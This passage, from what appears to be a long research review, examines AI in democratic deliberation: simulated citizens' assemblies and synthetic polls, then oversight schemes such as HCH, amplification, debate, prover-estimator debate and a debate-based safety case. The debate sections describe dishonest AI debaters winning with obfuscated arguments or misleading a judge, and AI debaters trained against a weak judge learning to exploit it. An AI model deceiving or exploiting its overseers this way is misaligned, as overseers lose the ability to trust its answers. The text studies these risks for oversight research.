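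Other critics object to the aim of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views through communication. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the choices built into the machine about what to optimise, which data to train on and how to count votes already favour one view of what deliberation is for. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas himself told a German newspaper that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name seemed to be used for publicity.

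For an evaluator, whether agreement is a good sign matters more than whether the machine deserves its name. Agreement can be a good sign if people reach it by answering each other's objections. But ideal deliberators may also discover disagreements they had not noticed, and scoring a system highest when everyone endorses the same words does little to reward it for revealing them. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can report a range of opinions. Their reply is partly convincing, because participants can criticise a statement that glosses over their differences, and the machine responds to criticism.

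*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Users of the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, and its makers accept that users may miss out on the relationships people build in person. The separation also has a benefit, since nobody can interrupt a shy participant or impress the group with a confident voice. Anyone defining ideal conditions has to decide, among other things, how much of each effect belongs in good deliberation.

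Tessler and colleagues report replicating their own findings in the virtual assembly. No independent team appears to have published a replication, although the questions and data are public.

### Minority views in AI summaries

An AI system that combines opinions can also affect a deliberation by leaving some of them out. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the machine's statements gave each side by comparing each statement's position with those of the members' opinions. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the first statements gave its opinions a weight of 29%. The weight rose to 36% after the criticisms, probably because minority members objected to the first statement and the machine revised it to accommodate them.

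Ordinary language models seem to do worse when they summarise many opinions at once. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, from 2025, introduced a collection of opinions called DeliberationBank and used 3,000 of them to test summaries by 18 models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. When off-the-shelf models rated summaries, their ratings agreed only to a limited extent with human ones, so the researchers trained a model specifically to rate them.

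The two findings are compatible, because the Habermas Machine handled five opinions at a time and gave the people who wrote them a chance to object, while the models in the DeliberationBank test had to compress many more opinions and had no such step. The Habermas Machine's makers hope to build a version for thousands, but its good result for groups of five is therefore weak evidence about how that version would perform. In their 2026 essay, they also point out that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English or another language, which would make the simulated election miscount their votes. Iris Marion Young's complaint that deliberation favours people with an educated way of speaking would then apply to the software as well.

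Suppose 3,000 citizens send their opinions to the government in the mosquito example, and only 30 of them propose a trial on a remote island. A summary that gave each idea space in proportion to its support would spend 1% of its length on the trial, and a slightly biased one would omit it. Either summary might be acceptable as a report on current public opinion, but both could seriously harm an assembly's deliberation, because members who never hear of the trial cannot choose it, even if most would have preferred it after hearing of it. A summary for deliberation should therefore include every distinct argument, however few people made it. An evaluator could test for this by giving some assemblies the summary and others a full list of the arguments, then comparing how often each group chooses the trial.

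## Can language models take the place of the human deliberators?

Estimating a reference distribution takes many human groups. In the earlier example, evaluators needed about 200 just to tell a 10% chance of "release" from a 20% chance. Language models could hold that many discussions at a small fraction of the cost. If their conclusions varied as people's do, evaluators could use them to estimate the distribution, and a government might decide that it no longer needed the assembly.

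To replace human deliberators, simulated citizens would have to start with roughly the opinions that real citizens hold and change their minds for roughly the same reasons. Tests, most of them from 2026, suggest that current models do neither reliably.

### Five agents discuss an assembly's question

*Can LLMs deliberate?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, introduces DelibSim, a program that runs discussions among language models and scores them. The experiment had 1,980 runs, each with five agents, on 12 questions that real citizens' assemblies had considered. In nine of the 11 configurations, all five agents were the same model, and the other two mixed models from different companies.

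In a third of the runs in *The Deliberative Deficit*, the agents answered a survey twice with nothing in between, which shows how much their answers change without discussion. In the other 1,320 runs, the agents spoke for two rounds between the surveys. Some received only brief instructions to deliberate, while others were also told to give reasons, aim at the common good and avoid premature consensus.

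DelibSim measures discourse quality with AQuA, a program trained on human coders' ratings to score contributions on qualities such as justification and respect. The agents averaged 2.94 out of 4, and the human speakers averaged 2.98. The comparison is loose because the human speeches came from Europolis, a deliberative poll, not from the 12 assemblies. A high score is also weak evidence of deliberation, because the rooms in Jang and colleagues' study scored about as well when no agent changed its mind.

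The other measure is the deliberative reason index (DRI), which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. It uses the survey of considerations and options described earlier. For each pair of participants, let c be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and p the correlation between their rankings of the options. Then

DRI = 1 − average of |c − p| over all pairs

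The index runs from −1 to 1. (*The Deliberative Deficit* prints the formula with the average doubled, but the range it gives fits only the version above.)

Suppose Abena and Kwame rank the three mosquito options identically (p = 1) and mostly agree on the considerations (c = 0.8). Efua disagrees with them about the considerations (c = −0.4 and −0.2) and ranks the options differently (p = −0.5 with each). The gaps between c and p are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so the DRI is 0.8. If Efua copied the others' ranking without changing her mind about the considerations, the gaps would be 0.2, 1.4 and 1.2, and the DRI would fall to about 0.07. A group therefore scores higher when its members understand why they disagree than when they agree on a ranking that their reasons don't support.

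In the human assemblies, the DRI rose by 0.099 on average. Among agents that deliberated with detailed instructions, it rose by about 0.03 more than among agents that answered twice without talking, and this small effect was not statistically significant after correction for testing many topics. The effect was largest, at about 0.24, on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The mosquito question also depends on contested values, so agents might do poorly on it too, although results for single topics are unreliable.

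The same survey gives a measure of diversity, the average distance between two participants' complete sets of answers.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the human assemblies | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| Agents with detailed instructions | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Agents with brief instructions | 6.6 | 6.9 |

The agents started closer together than the people did and moved slightly apart, whereas the people converged. The design explains some of this. Most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions and minimal randomness, while organisers of assemblies look for members who differ. Near-identical agents also have little room to converge. But mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5, half the human figure, so the use of identical models can't be the whole explanation.

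None of these measures compares conclusions. A group of agents could match an assembly on discourse quality, DRI and diversity and still choose release every time the assembly chose a trial. The experiment is good evidence that the agents' discussions work differently from people's, but it does not show how far the distribution of their conclusions is from the distribution among people.

Three papers appear to draw on one experiment, which an evaluator should count only once. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports 1,980 runs with the same topics, configurations and scores as *Can LLMs deliberate?*. For the code, it links to *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch* (2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI by Flechtner, who also wrote *The Deliberative Deficit*.

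### Agents modelled on assembly members

A separate study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, which *The Deliberative Deficit* summarises, gave the DRI survey to 54 language models and compared their answers with 526 human responses from 24 deliberations. People scored 0.34 on average and the models 0.18, and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. But people clearly outperformed only 23 of the models, and the other 31 scored about the same as people. The comparison also favoured the people, because they had just finished deliberating, while the models had neither deliberated nor read what was said. Preparing the models better might close some of the gap.

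Basing the agents on real people is one obvious improvement. In a pilot with two models and three topics, Flechtner sorted assembly members into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations. A language model then wrote a profile of each cluster's values, and five agents, one per profile, held the discussion.

Diversity before the discussion rose to 27.7, well above the 18.8 for humans. The clustering probably explains part of the excess. On a question about energy, the 29 members fell into clusters of 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1, and each cluster got one agent, so one unusual person had as much weight as nearly half the assembly. The profiles also described each cluster by the views that set it apart most, which would exaggerate the views of moderate people.

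The extra diversity did not make the agents deliberate as people do. In the human assemblies on these topics, agreement about the options rose by 0.104, more than the 0.077 rise in agreement about the considerations. Among the agents, agreement about the considerations rose by 0.066 and agreement about the options did not change. Flechtner concludes that the agents tend to fit their reasons to their preferences, while people do the reverse. This is possible, but the pilot had only 60 runs, and the agents were instructed to hold their assigned viewpoints consistently, which may have discouraged them from changing their rankings.

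Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* pursues a related idea by modelling agents on how real assembly members argue, to see whether the agents can speak for people missing from a small forum. This is less demanding than predicting a conclusion, because an agent could argue the fishermen's case well even if no one knew how a real fisherman would respond to the reply.

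### Simulated citizens and real opinion

If simulated citizens start with the wrong opinions, their deliberations are unlikely to end with opinions in the right proportions. In 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested whether simulated people's opinions match those of real people before any deliberation. Its *Methodology* (2026) describes how it used the characteristics of several thousand people on its survey panel to build a "digital twin" of each, then gave the twins questionnaires that those people had already answered.

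Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) tests AI twins of 6,700 people. The twins' percentages were off by an average of 13.3 points with GPT-5.1 and 11.4 points with Claude Opus 4.6. A random sample of that many real people would usually be within one or two points. Adding more twins would not help, because the error comes from the model, not the sample size.

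Simulated publics also tend to be too uniform. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of simulated adults said that China gains more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42% of real adults. Such an error would badly distort a distribution of conclusions. If random groups of 13 real adults voted without talking, about 28% of the groups would have a majority for that view, compared with practically all groups of simulated adults. An evaluator could mistake the uniformity produced by the model for a national consensus.

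Weighting the sample to match the census does not solve this, because the models also misjudge how opinions differ between groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate these differences. Jang and colleagues found a more basic error in a study of 640 simulated South Koreans and eight policy questions. In 110 comparisons where national surveys showed one group favouring an option more than another, the agents matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51.

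Predicting something that hasn't happened yet is a harder test. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated polls with the results of 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for averages of real polls from the same day. The gap is fairly small, and Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people. But voters' party loyalties are well documented, and nothing comparable exists for opinions on gene drives, let alone for what people would think of them after six weeks of study.

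### Replaying deliberations that took place

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from participants' records from the first survey, which gave their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. The researchers ran the simulation with six models.

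| Stage | Real panel in favour of resuming | Agents, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| After information | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31% to 49% |

These shares count only those who chose a side. The real panel had a majority for resuming, but the agents ended with a majority for halting in all six models, even though every model could state the panel's actual recommendation when the researchers asked directly. The replay was much simpler than the original, which lasted three days and included experts, so a more detailed simulation might do better. Reminding each agent of its participant's real first answer brought the final shares closer to the real panel's, to between 43% and 54%, but mainly because agents then stayed on the side they had been given.

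The agents also seem to change sides for the wrong reasons. The researchers showed them an argument against their position and varied only its stated source. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. When it was attributed to the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% switched. In the separate experiment on other policy questions, rooms of agents that started unanimously on one side usually ended close to rooms that started unanimously on the other. If a model's own leaning leads every discussion to the same position, repeated runs provide evidence of that leaning but little information about the citizens.

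*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) comes closer to comparing whole distributions of outcomes. The task was a well-known logic puzzle in which players choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replayed 100 human groups with one agent per person, and each agent started from that person's pre-discussion answer. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, with and without its reasoning mode.

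| Groups | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | Did not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11% | 13% | 76% |
| Agents, ordinary mode | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Agents, reasoning mode | 84% | 12% | 4% |

The human figure for disagreement is inflated, because about a fifth of the people never wrote anything and Shao counted their last selection as their final answer. In the 45 groups where everyone wrote something, 51% of the human groups agreed, compared with 85% of the matching agent groups in ordinary mode and 96% in reasoning mode. The total variation distance between agents and people in these groups is therefore at least 0.34 in ordinary mode and 0.44 in reasoning mode. Shao chose this fairer comparison after seeing the results, but a different correction gave almost the same gaps.

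The excess agreement may not carry over to the mosquito question, which, unlike the puzzle, has no correct answer. Shao mentions agents converging too little on a subjective task, which would fit DelibSim. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that agents ignore one another. When Shao hid the other agents' messages in ordinary mode, the rate of agreement fell from 87% to 31%. How much agents influence each other seems to depend on the model and the task, so this influence is hard to correct for.

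### The simulator has to be checked against people

A future simulator that passed all of these tests would have passed them on deliberations that people actually held, with limited time and uneven information. The reference distribution describes deliberation under conditions that no group has had. To test the simulator under those conditions, researchers would have to hold the deliberation it was meant to replace.

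Two simulators could both reproduce the six-week mosquito assembly perfectly and still disagree about a six-month assembly. One might predict the same percentages, while the other predicts that refusal will rise from 20% to 50%. Six-week assemblies can't show which is right, however many are held.

Engineers can trust calculations about bridges that nobody has built yet because they understand why the calculations work and have tested the parts. An evaluator who defends simulated deliberation on the grounds that all modelling goes beyond the data would need similar evidence that simulated citizens change their minds by the same process as real ones. Agents that respond mostly to their own previous words are evidence against this.

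Researchers could also test the extrapolation in steps. They could tune a simulator on one-day deliberations, have it predict the results of weekend deliberations, and then try it on assemblies lasting several weeks. Each success would make the next step more credible. They would need to use deliberations that took place after the model was trained, so that the results could not be in its training data. But they could only test predictions up to the longest and best deliberation that anyone has funded, which falls far short of Christiano's thinker with unlimited time.

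As a more modest check, Wali and Tayyab recommend holding a small deliberative poll on the subject first, comparing the simulated participants with the real ones, and scaling down the simulated changes if they are too large. This gives up part of the saving, and their own results suggest that a scaling factor that works for one set of questions may fail for others. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the models whose simulated changes were too large on questions about the other party, which the questionnaire called only "those people". When the researchers named the party, the model's change shrank from 1.36 points to 0.34, much closer to the human change of 0.21, but on questions about the participants' own party it went in the wrong direction.

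A bolder defence is that agents may differ from people because they deliberate better. They don't get tired, and many of Jang and colleagues' agents gave reasons for both sides. If they do deliberate better, a mismatch with a real poll would not be a defect, and reproducing the human groups' mistakes on the card puzzle would be a poor way to approach the ideal.

Shao's experiment shows why this is risky. Agents that seem close to ideal deliberators on one version of a puzzle can agree on a wrong answer to another version with the same logic. In reasoning mode, 84% of the agent groups agreed on the right answer to the original puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", only 25% did, and 74% agreed on a wrong answer. The new version was less natural, which may have made it harder, but the agents were just as unanimous when they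 were wrong. Shao could detect this because the puzzle has an answer key. The mosquito question has none, so an evaluator could not tell superior deliberation from a confident mistake.

Simulated discussions may still be useful to people who do not need the percentages. Jang and colleagues suggest using them to generate arguments for people to examine, and found that agents nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons over a debate. If one simulated run in a thousand came up with a trial on a remote island, the organisers could put that option in the briefing, regardless of how often real citizens would have thought of it. Jang and colleagues could not test whether the arguments cover those that real people would raise, because their surveys record opinions but not reasons. The organisers of an assembly could test this by generating a list of arguments beforehand and counting how many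 of the members' arguments were missing from it.

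## Can AI schemes reach conclusions that people could not reach unaided?

Some schemes replace the people who deliberate with simulated citizens. Others leave the judgement to a person and use AI to help that person take more into account. Their designers hope that a person could then reach in an hour the conclusion of a deliberation too long for anyone to hold.

### A person who consults copies of themselves

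Christiano, who proposed the imagined thinker with unlimited computing power, later described a different ideal in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In this ideal, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. When he asks it a sub-question, he is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask further copies, and so on. The name HCH reflects this recursion, since it is short for "humans consulting HCH".

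Suppose Hugh has to decide about the gene-drive mosquitoes. He could ask one copy how far they might spread, another how many lives they would save, and a third what the country owes its neighbours. The copy working on spread could ask others about wind, lifespan and shipping. If everyone except those at the bottom asks three sub-questions, a tree with ten levels below Hugh contains 88,573 people. At an hour each, that is about ten years of continuous thinking.

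One person who thought for ten years might still conclude something else, because people change as they think. Hugh's copies each start fresh and stop after an hour. They can give him far better information, but he has only an hour to decide how to weigh a neighbour's risk against a child's life, and any copy he asks for advice has the same limit. All the copies also share his blind spots. A reference distribution for a whole country would need a tree of different people and a rule for settling their disagreements.

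A commenter on Christiano's post points out that the definition may not pick out a single result. If Hugh always asks the machine the original question and repeats its answer, "trial" and "refusal" both fit the definition, because Hugh will repeat whichever one the machine gives. Cutting the tree off at a fixed depth solves this, since the copies at the bottom answer unaided and everything above follows from their answers. But the conclusion may then depend on the depth, much as an assembly's conclusion may depend on how many weeks it meets.

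### Amplification

Nobody can build Hugh's tree, so amplification trains a model to imitate it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a training process with four parts that run at the same time:

1. A person takes a question, puts several sub-questions to the current model, and answers the question in light of the replies.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person chooses sub-questions and combines the replies. This saves the person's time.
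3. The second model takes the person's place and, with the first model's help, answers many more questions.
4. The first model learns to give those answers directly, without asking sub-questions.

At the start, the model's replies are random, so the person can answer only what they could have answered alone. The model learns these easy answers, and with its help the person can answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns too. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates a huge team of copies of the person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version "imitative amplification", because the model imitates the person working with the model's help.

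Christiano and colleagues tested the process on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. Training this way was almost as fast as training a model on the correct answers. It took only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert that broke up the questions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But the expert was a hand-written program, so, as the researchers say, the experiments do not show whether people can break up real problems.

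Their realistic example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. The person could ask about usefulness, cost and risks, then divide each further, for instance by splitting cost into construction and maintenance. Combining the answers requires value judgements, which the researchers hope the model will learn from the person. With amplification, the person's values would therefore shape every level of the answer, whether or not the person would still hold them after longer reflection.

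### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements to defend rival answers. A judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

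"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to this, Bob wins. The debate leaves out nearly everything that could be said about the two places, but if both debaters are very good, Alice would have raised any better objection. One short exchange is therefore evidence about how all the others would have gone, just as one game between two Go champions is evidence about who is stronger.

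Debate resembles an interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover and can become convinced of something the verifier could never have worked out alone. Debate uses two provers with opposite aims. Suppose Alice says there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks her to divide her count between the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, so he picks a half with a wrong figure and asks her to divide it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge can then show that Alice's count is false just by checking her addition and whether that number is prime.

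Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to compare what a judge can settle with and without AI help. A judge working alone can solve problems that have a fast method (the class P). A judge who checks one system's answer can settle problems whose solutions are fast to check (NP). With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes problems that need a moderate amount of memory but could take an extremely long time to solve. The researchers stress that these are only analogies, since real AI systems are not perfect debaters and people are not algorithms.

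"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with handwritten digits. A program that could see only six pixels of each image identified 59.4% of the digits, and 88.9% when two AI agents competed to convince it by revealing pixels. So debate can make a weak judge much more accurate than it would be alone, at least when the judge can check every piece of evidence.

Debate penalises people for changing their minds, even when a good discussion would benefit from it. If Alice realises halfway through that Hawaii would be better than both Alaska and Bali, she loses, because she has conceded that her own answer was wrong. In the mosquito assembly, a member who arrives supporting release and then thinks of a trial helps everyone. Training is supposed to make up for debate's penalty by teaching Alice to foresee the objections and propose an option like the trial at the start.

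### Small errors in a large tree

Amplification and debate both assume that a question divides into parts that someone can check. Counting prime numbers divides perfectly, because the counts for two halves of a range add up to the count for the whole. Much of the mosquito question also divides reasonably well, into questions such as how far the insects fly and how long they live. It is harder to see which smaller questions would together settle how much risk a country may impose on its neighbours.

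Even a question that divides well into smaller ones can be answered wrongly if mistakes accumulate. Suppose an answer is right only if all three of the answers below it are right, and the people at the bottom of the tree are right 99% of the time. Answers are then right 97% of the time one level up, 91% after two levels, 76% after three, and 44% after four. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this, with accuracy falling slightly as questions needed more levels.

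If each person instead asks three copies the same question and takes the majority answer, accuracy rises from 99% to 99.97% in one step, provided the copies' mistakes are independent. But copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake they all make.

### Are people good enough as judges?

Irving and Askell define alignment by what people would conclude without their limitations. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they suggest that debate may make judges better if they are above some threshold of ability, and worse if they are below it. A strong judge can follow an argument they could not have invented, and will give up a bias when someone points it out. A weak judge accepts flattering evidence and resists correction, so the debaters learn to exploit this.

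Condorcet's jury theorem shows that majority voting has a threshold of this kind. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%.

Irving and Askell call their threshold "only intuition". They don't know which side of it people are on, and the answer could differ from question to question. The same citizen might be well above it when judging how mosquitoes breed but well below it when judging how much a foreigner's safety counts. In one of their informal trials, a layperson judged a debate between two experts on a question in theoretical computer science, and picked the liar because of a simple misunderstanding that the honest expert never noticed. The researchers fixed this in the next debate by letting the judge ask questions.

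Some researchers hope to find or train "superjudges", people who are unusually good at judging arguments, just as forecasting tournaments have found unusually accurate forecasters. This makes sense for factual questions. For a reference distribution, using superjudges could change whose conclusion the scheme returns, because they may not share the values of the citizens they judge for.

A false answer can win a debate even when the judge reasons well. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a game with an ideally rational judge. The debaters know everything about the world, and each argument reveals one true fact. The judge updates perfectly but hears only a limited number of arguments. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

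In the earlier example of two mosquito populations and a gene with two equally common variants, suppose the debaters have to say how likely a match is, and the populations do match. If each debater gets one argument, a debater who benefits from doubt can use it on something irrelevant. The judge then learns at most one population's variant and stays at 50%, so the best answer for both debaters is "50%", though both know the truth is 100%. If each gets two arguments, either can reveal both variants, so the other can't keep the judge in doubt. Kovařík and Carey prove that, in general, the true answer wins if each debater has at least as many arguments as there are relevant facts. With fewer, the error may be very large.

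The result is reassuring about questions with few relevant facts, but the mosquito question has very many, and some of the disagreement would remain even after the judge had heard them all.

### Arguments that nobody can check

A dishonest debater can also win with an argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that mosquitoes from the trial island could never reach the mainland, and supports the claim with a computer model of a thousand steps, one of which is wrong. Bob may be sure the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. If he picks one at random to challenge, he will almost certainly pick a sound one and lose. The judge can't just take his word that there is a mistake somewhere, because he could say the same about a sound argument.

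Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to UK AISI's research agenda, it came up in studies at OpenAI in which people played the debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to solve it by giving the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true.
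3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Bob can now challenge the argument without finding the mistake. If he gives each of the thousand steps a 99.9% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right. To defend it, Alice must show that a particular probability is wrong, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the mistake is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator like Bob can win on average against a dishonest prover like Alice, using not much more computing power than the prover has.

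But Bob can defeat some sound arguments in the same way. Even if all thousand steps were true, Alice would struggle to show that any of them deserved 100% rather than 99.9%. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly affect the conclusion. A case that needs only three of its five independent lines of evidence to hold is fairly stable. If Bob lowers each line from 95% to 90%, the conclusion falls only from 99.9% to 99.1%.

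Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that we should distrust unstable arguments anyway when they depend on imprecise human judgements. That is sensible, but it may exclude many of the questions for which people want a standard of ideal deliberation. The citizen who thought harm to the neighbours would be 20 times as large as the benefit of a release would favour release at a 4% chance of harm and oppose it at 6%. An argument that depends on such a precise estimate is unstable, and hard public decisions are often this close. This scheme would reject the prover's argument in such cases, whereas ideal deliberators would still reach a conclusion, though perhaps a different one each time they deliberated.

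The theory is also new. In a revision dated July 2026, the researchers report an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. That version defined stability using each claim's probability given the others, while the corrected version uses each claim's probability alone. Nobody had tested the scheme empirically when UK AISI wrote its agenda, which invites researchers to try it with human debaters.

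### Where the safety case relies on human judgement

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent that developers train by debate and then use for AI research in an isolated data centre. The sketch specifies what debate should achieve by describing a computation, called M, that is too large to run. M would produce every possible argument and counterargument, follow every branch to the end, and have simulated human judges decide each one.

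M resembles ideal deliberation because it represents the complete discussion that nobody could hold. The safety case depends on two claims, that a system trained by debate returns roughly what M would return and that M's results are nearly always true. Prover-estimator debate is meant to help with the first claim. The second depends on the people whose judgement M simulates.

UK AISI therefore assumes that the judges make limited systematic errors, and that the software simulating them adds few of its own. Random errors should cancel out during training, but if most judges share a bias, M would repeat it in every branch where it matters. The structure of the argument can also hide problems. If "confined" means "on an island" in one branch and "unable to breed elsewhere" in another, each judge may approve a claim that is true in its own branch, and the conclusion may still be false.

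UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. It proposes trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where researchers can check the judges' decisions against the truth, but warns that the results may not carry over to subjects where they can't. In those subjects, researchers could look only for biases they already know about.

The sketch also leaves out the hardest questions, including those that involve value judgements, and covers only uses in which a few mistakes can do little damage. Deciding whether to release the mosquitoes does involve value judgements, and a few mistakes could do a lot of damage. Even within the sketch's limits, UK AISI does not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

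### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people and several AI models as judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

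In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which could be true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. Judges chose a statement both before and after the debate or consultancy.

| Judge and condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
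| People, debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, confidence-weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

After a debate, accuracy improved significantly both for individual people (p = 0.028) and for weighted votes. The changes for the related subtopic and for consultancy were not significant. This is good evidence that reading a debate corrected some false beliefs, but weaker evidence that people became good judges. They gave 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after, and guessing by coin toss would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. People in the debate condition also started ten percentage points below those in the consultancy condition, so they had more room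 to improve. They finished only nine points above them, a gap that could easily be chance with groups of this size.

Discussing the debate for three to ten minutes did not improve the groups' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The successful weighted votes combined separate judgements, giving more weight to confident ones.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 and significantly harmed Gemma, a small model. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, but that could be chance (p = 0.068). The researchers also gave AI judges true or false beliefs through their instructions and had them confer. In panels of three copies of one model, judges who disagreed with the other two gave up right answers 26% of the time and wrong answers 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models with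 different personas, but the difference between the two kinds of panel was not significant for panels of three.

Carro and colleagues note that no outside experts checked their statements and that the questions needed little step-by-step reasoning. They report that in earlier work, debate helped most when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and did not consistently help otherwise. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training AI debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. This exploitation is an early sign of the harm Irving and Askell expect below their threshold.

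### Does honesty pay?

A judge's accuracy can make a bad scheme look good. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI system tells them. Current models usually argue for the right answer if they may choose, so this judge would score very well without overseeing anything. The researchers propose measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

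agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that instead. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so honesty gives the system no advantage over lying.

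A small test used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents. On a related score that runs from −2 to 2, debate got 1.37 to 1.42, a judge with no help got 1.24, and consultancy got 0.28 to 0.37. The score equals 4p − 2 if the judge gives the true answer the same probability p in both cases. If so, debate raised that probability from about 81% to about 85%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that consultancy did much worse than no help because questioning the adviser made the judge easier to manipulate.

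### What a test with known answers leaves out

Each of these tests needs an answer key. The agent score difference requires someone to label one answer true and the other false before the test begins. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that evaluators could extend this measure to other tasks by giving each possible answer a value, but nobody knows those values for the mosquito question.

Questions with a known answer also can't show what a scheme does when ideal deliberators would disagree. Debate rewards the answer most likely to win, so well-trained debaters might propose a trial every time, even if 30% of ideal deliberations ended differently. A mathematics problem wouldn't reveal this flaw, because always giving the answer most likely to win earns full marks there.

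The judges' mistakes may also have different causes. People in the October experiment were wrong because they lacked information, which the honest debater could supply. A citizen who gives too little weight to a foreigner's life may already have all the facts. The honest debater can then offer only reasons, and a dishonest one can offer reasons she would rather hear. So judges' success at correcting factual mistakes is weak evidence that they would correct mistakes about how much a life matters.

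An evaluator could turn the mosquito question into a factual one by asking the debaters how often ideal deliberation would end in a trial. One debater might then argue for 70% and the other for 40%, and the judge would not have to settle the value question personally. But a debate has to end with a claim the judge can check, and nobody can check the result of a deliberation that never took place.

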